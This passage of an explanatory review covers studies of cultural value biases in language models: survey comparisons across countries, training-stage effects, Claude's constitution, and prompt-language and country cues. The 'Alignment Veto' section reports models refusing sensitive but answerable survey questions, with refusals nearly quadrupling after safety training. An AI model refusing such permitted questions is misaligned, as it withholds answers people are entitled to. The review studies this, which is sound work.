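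GPT's answers were closest to those of Americans but not typical of them. When the researchers reduced the survey variables to a few underlying dimensions, GPT fell among Western countries on the first two, which accounted for about a third of the variation. On the third and fourth, it was an outlier compared with the human populations. A two-axis chart such as the Inglehart–Welzel map can't show that kind of difference.

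Besides comparing opinions, Atari and colleagues gave GPT a task in which it had to choose the two that belong together from three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. Of the 31 human populations compared, those in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland made choices closest to GPT's.

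Another task asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies do when they describe themselves, and gave fewer family ties and social roles. Tao and colleagues used an "average human being" prompt, so at least part of the apparent Western default may come from a Western picture of the average person.

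The published analysis covers a GPT model from 2023 or earlier. Atari later told MacAndrew (*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, 2026) that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results were largely unchanged.

### Estimates of moral values in 48 countries

Language models also give a skewed picture of people when they have to estimate the values of a named population. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* with a questionnaire on six moral foundations, or kinds of moral concern. Care is about compassion, Equality about equal treatment and outcomes, and Proportionality about rewarding people according to merit. Loyalty is about one's group, Authority about leaders and traditions, and Purity about sanctity and avoiding degradation.

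The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements from 1 to 5. Models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated how the average person in each country would answer. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. They adjusted the human results to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

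The models overestimated Care more than most other moral foundations and underestimated Purity in particular. They tended to overestimate both Care and Authority in Western nations, and they underestimated Equality and Purity in most countries, especially less Western ones. Across all foundations combined, they could overestimate how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia cared about morality, and underestimate it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Overall, their estimates were furthest from survey answers in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

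Language does not explain the pattern. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using local languages for both the people and the models, and the models again underestimated non-Western values. The same happened with a different theory of morality, which focuses on forms of cooperation such as helping family and returning favours, and with data from 63 countries. However, the original sample was recruited online, so it probably overrepresents educated and globally connected people. Such people may differ more from their neighbours in poorer countries than in rich ones.

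This study shows that the models' predictions about Moroccans were wrong, but it didn't test whether the models would give a Moroccan Western advice. The GPT models it tested are also old (OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024), so their successors may make larger or smaller errors.

### Newer models, and models built in China

If the Western lean came only from American companies, models from Chinese companies should not have it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 144 WVS questions with data from 66 countries and regions. Each model stated what percentage of its answers would go to each option, and the researchers compared these percentages with the actual ones in each country. Their score is 1 minus the normalized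 Wasserstein distance (the distance divided by its largest possible value), so a perfect match scores 1.

DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 0.897 for similarity to those of people in the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. On a question with four ordered answers, the model's answers would have to move an average of 0.31 steps to match Americans' answers and 0.64 steps to match Egyptians'. The model was not especially close to China. GPT-5 had the best average score across all countries, 0.862.

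Their results for China and Germany allow a direct comparison of American and Chinese models. These are the scores when the questions were in English and the prompt named no country:

| Model | Developer's country | Score for China | Score for Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | United States | 0.7816 | 0.7993 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.8152 | 0.8468 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.8348 | 0.8826 |
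| Llama 3 | United States | 0.8235 | 0.8441 |
| Aya 23 | Canada | 0.8038 | 0.8175 |
| Qwen2.5 | China | 0.8273 | 0.8541 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.7952 | 0.8280 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.8174 | 0.8543 |

Every model's answers, including those of the three models from China, were closer to Germans' answers than to Chinese people's. GPT-5 was closer to the Chinese answers than any of those three models. This was still true when the questions were in Chinese, where GPT-5 scored 0.860 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.850.

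Some countries' answers lie close to the global average, so Liu and colleagues also scored the average human answers against each country. Chile's answers were closer to that average than to DeepSeek-R1's, so the model's high score for Chile does not show a bias towards Chile. For the United States, the model and the human average scored about the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the human average for some developed countries but lower for most countries, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. Its answers are therefore skewed towards several rich countries, but not especially towards the United States.

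Hofstede's questionnaire gave a more American result. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested six models on it, 20 times for each combination of language and prompt. The study summed the differences between a model's scores and a country's on all six dimensions, and counted a total of 90 or less as strong alignment. In English, with no country named, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76.25, GPT-5 was 76.75 and GPT-4o was 86.5. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under every prompt, even in Chinese with an instruction to answer as a Chinese person.

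GPT-4 was an exception. Although it is an American model, it was closer to China (127.75 points) than to the United States (191.75 points), but too far from either to count as aligned. GPT-4.1 was 89.25 points from China when the questions were in Chinese, and was the only model to align strongly with that country.

Two features of the method limit what these distances show. Luther and Brown used only two countries as references, so a model that came out closer to the United States than to China might have been closer still to the Netherlands or Australia. They also set the constants in Hofstede's formulas so that the range of results was centred on 50. Hofstede's published scores for the United States are, overall, nearer to 50 than those for China, so this choice makes an American result more likely. The differences between models are more reliable, since the same constants apply to all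 of them, and they suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of its model's answers.

### When models do resemble their home countries

Other researchers have found that nationality matters. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) used 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates, instead of questionnaires. One statement was "Unpaid internships should be banned." A group of language models rated what agreement with each statement would imply on Hofstede's dimensions, and four people checked a sample of the ratings.

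Two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, then judged the statements in English, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, judged them in Chinese. The American models generally supported the ban on unpaid internships, while the Chinese ones tended to oppose it, which the researchers interpret as greater acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do in Hofstede's data. If the directions were independent coin tosses, all six would match by chance once in 64 tries. The actual chance is higher because one statement can count toward several dimensions.

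In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and found distinct cultural perspectives. However, *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how American and Chinese models translate Chinese political texts, cites an evaluation in which models clustered more by how their developers had aligned them than by where those developers were based.

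The findings of Negru and colleagues are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, partly because they answer different questions. Liu and colleagues studied which population a model is closest to, while Negru and colleagues studied how American and Chinese models differ from each other. Their comparison included only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which can make a small difference look large.

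Suppose a researcher compares American and Chinese models on 100 statements about individualism. Both groups take the individualist side on 80 statements and disagree on the other 20, where the American models take the individualist side 15 times and the Chinese models 5 times. Across all 100 statements, the American models take the individualist side 95 percent of the time and the Chinese models 85 percent, so both are strongly individualist. If the researcher drops the 80 shared answers, the figures become 75 and 25 percent, and the two groups look like opposites. The American models are more individualist in both calculations, but only the full set shows how individualist each group is.

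Language may add to the contrast, since each group answered in its own country's main language. When Liu and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.850. Negru and colleagues report that their models' values mostly stayed the same when the language changed, so language probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A Chinese model can therefore answer more like people in China than an American model does, and still answer more like Germans or Americans than like people in China.

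### Western, American, self-expressive or rich?

"Western" roughly describes the populations closest to most of the models in these studies. It fits better than "English-speaking" because Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands are often among the closest matches. The label is a more reliable guide to which populations are distant than to which is closest. Studies with different questions and models disagree about whether the closest country is Finland, Australia or the United States, but they repeatedly find countries in Africa and the Middle East among the most distant.

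The evidence for a specifically American default is mixed. *Which Humans?* supports it, as does the earlier finding by Sukiennik and colleagues that the United States was by far the best match on Hofstede's dimensions. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, however, GPT models were closer to northern Europe and Australia. Americans are more religious and more attached to tradition than most people in those countries, and questions about religion and tradition count heavily on the map. Hofstede's scores include no questions about God or abortion, so a model can match the United States on his dimensions while falling closer to the Nordic countries on the map.

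Secular values and self-expression are measured on separate axes, and the evidence that models lean toward self-expression is stronger. All five GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested leaned that way, as did all ten models with a usable position in the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, including models from Chinese developers. On the secular axis, GPT-3.5-turbo scored close to Sweden, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. Two models might therefore both give tolerant answers about homosexuality but differ on how important religion should be.

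Atari and colleagues found that a country's wealth predicted its similarity to GPT better than its cultural distance from the United States did, and DeepSeek-R1's skew toward developed countries fits this pattern. But wealth alone can't be enough, because Taiwan is rich and GPT-4o's default position on the map was 2.40 units from it, almost exactly the average distance for all countries. We also can't tell from national figures whose answers a model resembles within a country, although *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented the health attitudes of people with more education and income more accurately.

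These descriptions overlap because rich countries tend to score high on self-expression and many of them are Western, so a ranking of 65 nations can't fully separate the possible explanations. Of the four, a lean toward self-expression has the most support. It has appeared in every GPT model placed on the Inglehart–Welzel map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and in smaller models from several developers. The evidence for GPT-5 and the DeepSeek models is narrower. Their answers are closer to those of Americans or Germans than to those of people in China, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Luther and Brown placed these models on the map.

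## Where does the default come from?

Models from American and Chinese companies lean toward self-expression values, so part of the cause is probably something their developers have in common. Researchers have suggested three possible causes: the large share of English in pretraining text, the examples and preferences developers use in post-training, and principles written by a small group of people in one country. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to change one and leave the rest of the training alone. Companies rarely publish enough about their best-known models to allow this, so much of the evidence comes from small open models.

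### How much does the share of English explain?

Wang and colleagues attributed the English-centred answers of early GPT models to the dominance of English in their training data. English also made up about 90 percent of Llama 2's pretraining text, according to Meta's 2023 paper on the model. Kim and Baek (2024) report in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* that the non-English share for Llama 3, released in 2024, was more than 5 percent, spread over more than 30 languages.

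A language's share of the training text is weak evidence about a model's values, because it reflects which language people wrote in and not what they believed. English text includes Nigerian sermons, Indian newspapers and translations of Confucius. Pretraining teaches a model to continue all of them, and their proportions don't determine which attitude it will express when someone asks for advice. A large share of English also doesn't explain why GPT-4o was closest to Finland on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

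Kim and Baek compared several open models on 209 World Values Survey questions in 55 countries. Models in the Yi family, whose Chinese developer trained them on large amounts of both English and Chinese text, matched non-Western countries better than most of the other models. The Llama 3 models also matched Asian countries better than Llama 2 had, but a larger share of non-English text may not be the reason. Llama 2's training data contained 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3's contained 15 trillion, so the amount of non-English text grew from at most about 0.2 trillion tokens to at least 0.75 trillion, even if its share stayed the same or fell. The models also differed in other ways. Every prompt named a country, so the comparison measured how well the models predicted each population's answers, not the values the models express by default.

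*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) studied which countries models mention when the prompt names none. The researchers wrote 1,320 open questions, such as which values shape family life, and translated them into 23 more languages. They told eight models to choose a place themselves and answer briefly. Depending on the model, 43 to 78 percent of the replies referred to a country where the language of the question is official. Among the other countries, Japan was mentioned most often, or tied with the United States for first, in six of the eight models.

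Models mentioned more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (rank correlation 0.84). They mentioned an average of 157 different countries in English and 49 in Hausa. The amount of pretraining text therefore seems to affect how many countries a model mentions, although languages with more web text probably also have more post-training examples. These results concern the topics models mention, which can differ from the values they express. For example, a model that uses Japan to illustrate the role of neighbours may still give advice that would suit someone from Finland.

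### What instruction tuning changes

To find out when the preference for Japan and the United States appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested OLMo, a family of models whose developer releases a copy after each stage of training. They used only English and reworded the questions as sentences to complete, to suit base models (which have only been through pretraining). They scored how evenly each copy's answers were spread across countries, with 1 meaning perfectly even.

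| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the change occurred during instruction tuning. The number of countries mentioned also rose at this stage, from 88 to 151 for OLMo-2-32B, but the tuned models mentioned Japan and the United States more often. Among eight other open models with only a base and a final version, the score fell in seven and rose by 0.01 in the eighth, Gemma-2-9B.

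Instruction tuning can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training, asking them 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers trained copies of the same base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (machine-written tasks).

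Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral position on immigration by 0.38, and this probability reached roughly its peak within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The two trained copies started from the same base model, so the training examples must have caused the difference.

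A later round of preference training usually had less effect, although one method raised support for climate action by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected replies tend to express similar values. When they built pairs of replies that expressed different values, preference training could change the models' positions. So a rater's preference for frankness can affect a model only if one of the two replies is franker than the other.

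The experiment also shows how values could spread from one company's model to another's. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the WildChat copies became neutral because GPT-3.5 often gave neutral replies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this kind of transfer with the opinions of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained models on different mixtures of two groups' majority answers, then used some of these models to teach smaller ones from other families. The preferences carried over even when the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. This might help explain why models from different countries have similar defaults, though the experiment didn't involve national cultures.

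The same experiment suggests that a small imbalance in the training examples can become a larger one in a model's answers. On questions covered in training, the models generally sided with the larger group more often than its share of the examples would predict. The effect was smaller on new questions and when the models could reason before answering. If most of a company's examples reflect one country's views, its model could express those views even more consistently than the examples do.

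### How safety training affects answers

Developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse some requests. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects models' responses to questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They took 1.53 million human answers from the WVS and the Arab Opinion Index, and sorted 864 questions by sensitivity. The 29 most sensitive questions covered subjects such as homosexuality, violence and whether a woman should be president.

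The researchers asked each question in three ways: without naming a country, by telling the model to answer as a resident of a particular country (the persona framing), and by asking how an average person from that country would answer (the observer framing). In English, models refused 24.1 percent of the sensitive questions under the persona framing and 17.6 percent under the observer framing. For example, one version of OLMo refused to say, as a Libyan, how far homosexuality can be justified. When asked how an average Libyan would answer, it gave 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, close to the Libyan average of 1.1. The observer framing generally brought answers closer to the national averages, but it matched the spread of opinion within each country less well.

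The study covered 26 models, of which three were base models, six came from intermediate stages of post-training and 17 were final versions. The most useful comparison is between copies of the same model. These are the results for OLMo-3-32B on the sensitive questions under the persona framing, where a closeness of 1 would mean that the model's answers exactly matched the national averages:

| Stage | Questions refused | Closeness of the answers given |
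|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final version | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled between instruction tuning and the final version, while the answers the model did give stayed closer to the surveys than before. Closeness also rose on the questions that all four versions of the smaller OLMo-3-7B answered, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference training, so later versions skipping the hard questions does not fully explain the improvement.

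Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly suppresses a model's cultural knowledge rather than erasing it. They attribute the suppression to preference training, but the figures for OLMo-3-32B only partly support this. Preference training doubled the refusal rate, but the rate was still slightly below the base model's, and the larger increase came afterwards. The base model's rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that only continues text may fail to answer without refusing.

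They also looked for further evidence of suppression in the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers at the moment of refusal. On the 29 sensitive questions, the averages of these hidden answers were closer to the surveys than the answers models gave, by 0.025 on the same scale. That difference disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, though the full spread of probabilities remained somewhat closer to the human one. Pooling the models may also affect the result, because some refuse far more often than others. When models were considered individually, the hidden spread was closer on the 29 questions in 11 of 17. Other experiments could switch many refusals on or off by changing activity inside two models, which is stronger evidence that those models still had an answer to give.

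On average, models refused sensitive questions 7.3 percentage points more often than neutral ones. The gap falls to 6.2 points after correcting for replies that an automatic judge wrongly counted as refusals. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than neutral ones, so safety training doesn't have to produce this gap.

Refusing more often is not the same as giving more Western answers. When no country was named, most models gave answers outside the range of those they gave for the 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Zahraei and colleagues take this as evidence of a Western default. But they compared the models only with countries in that region, so the result shows that the default differs from how the models portray the region, not whether it is Western.

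In their tests, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries 46.5 percent of the time when asked in English and 66.5 percent when asked in Arabic, even though the surveys show real differences, such as those between the Gulf states and the Maghreb. Switching to Arabic removed 51.9 percent of the variation between countries in Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but only 22.6 percent in those of ALLaM, a model trained specifically on Arabic and English. Training on more Arabic text may therefore help a model distinguish Arab countries, although the two models also differ in other ways. Refusals may cause some of this uniformity, but fine-tuning on survey answers can also reduce differences between countries.

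### Did a written constitution give Claude its values?

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a set of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own replies. Some of the principles draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and one is to prefer the least discriminatory response. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) investigated whether the resulting values resemble those of particular countries.

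The study used 55 WVS questions on which countries differ widely, covering morality, gender, religion, tolerance, politics and the economy. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each question five times in survey form, and Pourdavood compared its answers with averages from 90 countries. A second test turned the questions into requests for advice, such as one from a parent in a traditional family who asks how to respond to a son who has just come out as gay. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 rated the values each reply implied, and its ratings closely matched those of a human who checked 40 replies.

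In survey form, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and most weakly with Libya's (0.28). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77. Claude scored 1.88 for self-expression values, just above Denmark, the highest-scoring country, at 1.87. Claude therefore shows the same lean found in GPT models.

On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers also fell outside the range of the national averages. Pourdavood describes them as positions that no human population holds, but this result is likely when a single model's answers are compared with averages. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. More than half of the people in that country must have answered 9 or 10, so Claude's answer was probably common there.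 The result for income equality is harder to explain this way, because Claude answered 2 and the national averages ran from 4.37 to 9.37.

In the advice test, Pourdavood added a line saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Egypt and Bangladesh. The rated values changed by only about 0.11 standard deviations on average. The rating stayed the same in three quarters of the comparisons, and when it changed, it moved toward the named country's survey average 60 percent of the time. A user's location is weak evidence of what the user believes, so a description longer than one line might have had more effect.

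Removing the instructions that introduced the survey raised Claude's refusal rate from 14.9 to 44.4 percent, but the answers it still gave were almost the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also gave similar answers. These checks suggest that the values come from Claude's training and not from the survey instructions, but Pourdavood acknowledges that the study can't separate the effects of the constitution from those of the pretraining text or human feedback.

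OpenAI's GPT models also lean toward self-expression, so Claude's constitution can't be the only source of that lean. The constitution may have made Claude's answers more extreme, as Pourdavood suggests, because a principle that favours the least discriminatory response rewards answers at the end of a scale. Pourdavood's single-author preprint can't test this because it has no comparison model trained in the same way on a different constitution. According to Pourdavood, Huang and colleagues had earlier trained a model on a constitution based on contributions from about 1,000 Americans, and that model showed less bias on some measures than one trained on the researchers' own constitution. All the contributors were American, so the experiment couldn't show what a constitution from another culture would do.

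### Which explanation has the most support?

The evidence is strongest for post-training. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base model on different examples, and the model's opinions changed. This shows that post-training can set a model's values, but the experiment covered political topics and used public datasets, so it doesn't establish that post-training gave commercial models their Western defaults. The OLMo comparisons show that instruction tuning concentrates a model's mentions on fewer countries and that later stages increase refusals, but neither result shows a shift toward Western values.

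The evidence that the default comes from pretraining is less direct. Kim and Baek found differences between models trained on different mixes of languages, but those models also differed in size, design and amount of training text. Tests of base models are inconclusive because these models answer surveys so poorly. When the prompt named no country, the three base models in the study by Zahraei and colleagues missed the regional averages by 44 to 46 percent of the scale, compared with 26 to 34 percent for the other models. A base model could already have a Western lean that is hard to detect in such inaccurate answers.

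The evidence on written principles shows only that a model trained with a constitution has values close to those of northern Europe. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model in the same way, one on a constitution written in Jakarta and the other on one written in San Francisco. Any consistent difference between their default values would have to come from the constitutions.

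## Does changing the language or naming the country change a model's values?

Changing the language of a prompt and naming a country both change a model's answers, but naming a country is more likely to bring them closer to what people there say in surveys. Neither reliably overrides the model's default values. The question matters because most users can't retrain a model and can only change the prompt.

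Barkin's friend apparently gave ChatGPT only the language. If he had written in English and added "I am from Indonesia", he would have given only the country.

### Separating the two cues

To tell the cues apart, a researcher asks a model the same question in four ways:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Neither cue | Country only |
| **Local language** | Language only | Both cues |

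Comparing the two English prompts measures the effect of naming the country, and comparing the two prompts that name the country measures the effect of language. Comparing only the prompt that has neither cue with the one that has both wouldn't show which cue caused any change. The cues may also overlap. If a model already treats a question in Japanese as coming from someone in Japan, naming the country will change little.

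The design can't separate the effect of language from the effect of naming the country for Nigeria when the researcher uses English as the local language. An English prompt that names no country may not be neutral, since a model could answer as if the user were American. A change in the answer also isn't always an improvement. If a country's average on some question is 3 and a cue moves the model's answer from 5 to 7, the answer is now further from the country's average.

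### Ten models in 11 languages

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested the effects of changing the prompt language and naming a country on ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen. They used 24 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey. They paired each of 11 languages with one population: Arabic (Egypt, or Arab countries for Hofstede's data), Chinese (China), Dutch (the Netherlands), English (the United States), German (Germany), Hindi (India), Japanese (Japan), Persian (Iran), Portuguese (Brazil), Russian (Russia) and Turkish (Turkey). Native speakers corrected the translations. They ran every prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 responses between November 2024 and April 2025.

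Three of the four prompts were in the local language. One specified no perspective, one asked for a reply "from the perspective of a human", and one asked for the perspective of, for example, a Brazilian person. The fourth was in English and named the country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté left the prompt with no perspective out of their main analysis because models alternated between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes called leisure very important and sometimes not at all important, explaining that an artificial intelligence doesn't need any. They therefore used the "human" prompt to test the effect of language alone.

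Changing the language affected the models' answers about as much as naming a country did. On the WVS items, the spread of the models' answers was 16 percent of their average across the 11 languages and 18 percent across the 11 countries named in English, compared with 21 percent among the actual populations. On Hofstede's items, changing the language had a larger effect than naming a country (21 percent against 15 percent).

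The two cues differed much more in whether the answers moved in the right direction. In this table, 1 would mean that the models' answers followed people's answers perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated:

| Correlation with people's answers | Language only | Both cues | Country only, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across countries, for each Hofstede dimension | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Across countries, for each WVS item | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
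| Across WVS items, for each country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The first two rows measure whether a model's answers to a question vary across countries as people's answers do. Naming the country in English gave the best match, and switching to the local language as well made the match worse. The last row measures whether, within each country, the model gives high and low ratings to the same things as people there do. On that measure, naming the country worked about equally well in English and in the local language.

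Some of the effect of language may come from how the survey questions are translated. The WVS item on "having casual sex" becomes sex "with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships" in German, and sex outside a formal relationship in Arabic. A model may therefore give a stricter answer in Arabic because the question is different.

The averages in the last row also depend heavily on a few countries. When English prompts named the United States, Germany, Japan or the Netherlands, the models' answers had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with those of people there, compared with 0.20 for India. The models' answers as "an Indian person" correlated far more strongly with the answers of Americans (0.72) and Germans (0.67). Their answers as "an Arab person" correlated more strongly with Indians' answers (0.57) than their answers as "an Indian person" did, and more strongly with the answers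 of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than with those of Egyptians (0.48).

The Egyptian figure is less certain than the others because interviewers in Egypt didn't ask four of the 23 questions compared here, including those on homosexuality and sex before marriage. Still, the pattern suggests that the word "Arab" made the models' answers more traditional in general rather than specifically Egyptian.

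Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the answers. A model that rated everything two points more acceptable than Germans do would still correlate perfectly with them. The high figures for Germany and the Netherlands therefore mean that the models rank issues much as people there do, but the actual ratings may differ.

### Does a more fluent model have closer values?

A model might fail to match the values of a language's speakers because it doesn't know the language well enough. If so, models with better language skills should match those values more closely. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They compared Google's open Gemma models, which range from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with successive OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o.

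The researchers told the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their replies, without naming a country or asking for the model's own opinion. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each reply as for or against. If seven of the ten imagined Danes were in favour, the model scored 0.7 on that topic. The researchers compared its scores across topics with the shares of real people in favour. They measured language ability separately, using the model's average score on standard tests in each language.

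Their statistical model had roughly this form:

closeness = baseline for the model + a × consistency + b × language ability

b could differ for each language and each family of models. For Gemma, it was positive in all four languages, so the models that were better at Danish also matched Danish opinion more closely. For OpenAI's models, it was negative or indistinguishable from zero in every language except English, so being better at Danish did not bring them closer to Danish opinion.

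The difference between the families suggests that fluency alone isn't enough. The Gemma models differ mainly in size, whereas OpenAI also changed its training methods from one model to the next. Any of those changes could have affected the models' values while their language skills improved. But each family has only a few models, so one unusual model could change the result.

Consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when the researchers repeated a topic, was a better predictor than language ability of how closely the model matched a population's values. Some of that link is mathematically inevitable, because random variation weakens any correlation. The highest expected correlation between two noisy measures is roughly the square root of the product of their consistencies. If a model's answers correlate at 0.4 from one round to the next and a population's at 0.8, the model's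 expected score would be only about √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57, even if it had exactly that population's values. A more consistent model can therefore score higher without representing the population's values any better.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, extended the test of language alone to all the countries in the WVS and the European Values Study. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether acts such as divorce, tax fraud and political violence can be justified, in the languages people in each country had used to answer the surveys. For a country with several languages, they weighted the model's answers in each language by that language's share of the interviews.

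The model's answers varied considerably from one language to another, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between rich Western countries and the rest of the world than people's answers did. The model condemned cheating and bribery almost equally in every language, but its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's did.

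A test like this can't show whether a model distinguishes between countries that share a language, because the prompts for those countries are nearly identical. Zahraei and colleagues named the countries in their prompts and found that models often gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking ones.

### Advice to people from ten countries

In all of these tests, the models give opinions or imagined survey replies. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) applied the four-prompt design to advice instead. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or whether an eldest child should move abroad. To name the country, he added a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models rated each reply from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and he averaged their ratings.

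This table shows how the cues changed the advice. The first two columns give Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The last column is in points on the five-point scale. Negative numbers mean more collectivist advice.

| Model | Language only, compared with neither cue | Country only, compared with neither cue | Local language added when the country is named |
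|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.14 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 | −1.21 | +0.14 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 | −0.61 | +0.09 points |

Changing the language and naming the country each made all three models' advice more collectivist when done alone, and naming the country had the larger effect. The baseline for these comparisons was only ten replies per model, one for each dilemma, with neither change made.

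When the prompt already named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice also became more individualist, by two thirds as much as Gemini's, but the change was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes from this that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country, but the evidence for a real difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini is weak.

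The p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a result at least this strong, were 0.017 for Claude, 0.034 for Gemini and 0.097 for GPT-5.4. A common correction for testing three models lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0167, which none of the results meets. The opposite reactions of Claude and Gemini therefore need to be tested again with more dilemmas. A change of 0.14 on a five-point scale would also be hard for a user to notice.

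The audit's best-known figure is less reliable. Jeripity Venkata reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's own values, with the largest gap for Nigeria (1.85), but less individualist than people's values in Japan (−0.43). He calculated these gaps by subtracting a rescaled WVS answer from the rating of the advice. The two scales don't measure the same thing, and some of the pairings are loose. For example, he compared advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. He also lists the divorce item as question 45, whereas Vicario and colleagues took theirs from a block numbered 177 to 195. If he used the wrong survey questions, the gaps for individual countries are wrong too. The comparisons between prompts don't use survey data, so these problems don't affect them.

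### Claude's conversations in 20 languages

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most common on the company's website.

The researchers started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's replies, and grouped similar ones by hand into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical technique looked for values that tend to appear together. Warm replies, for example, are often also encouraging and less often rigorous. This produced four axes:

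- Deference or caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against harm.
- Warmth or rigor: encouraging the person, or stressing accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining fully, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: showing uncertainty, or delivering a polished and confident answer.

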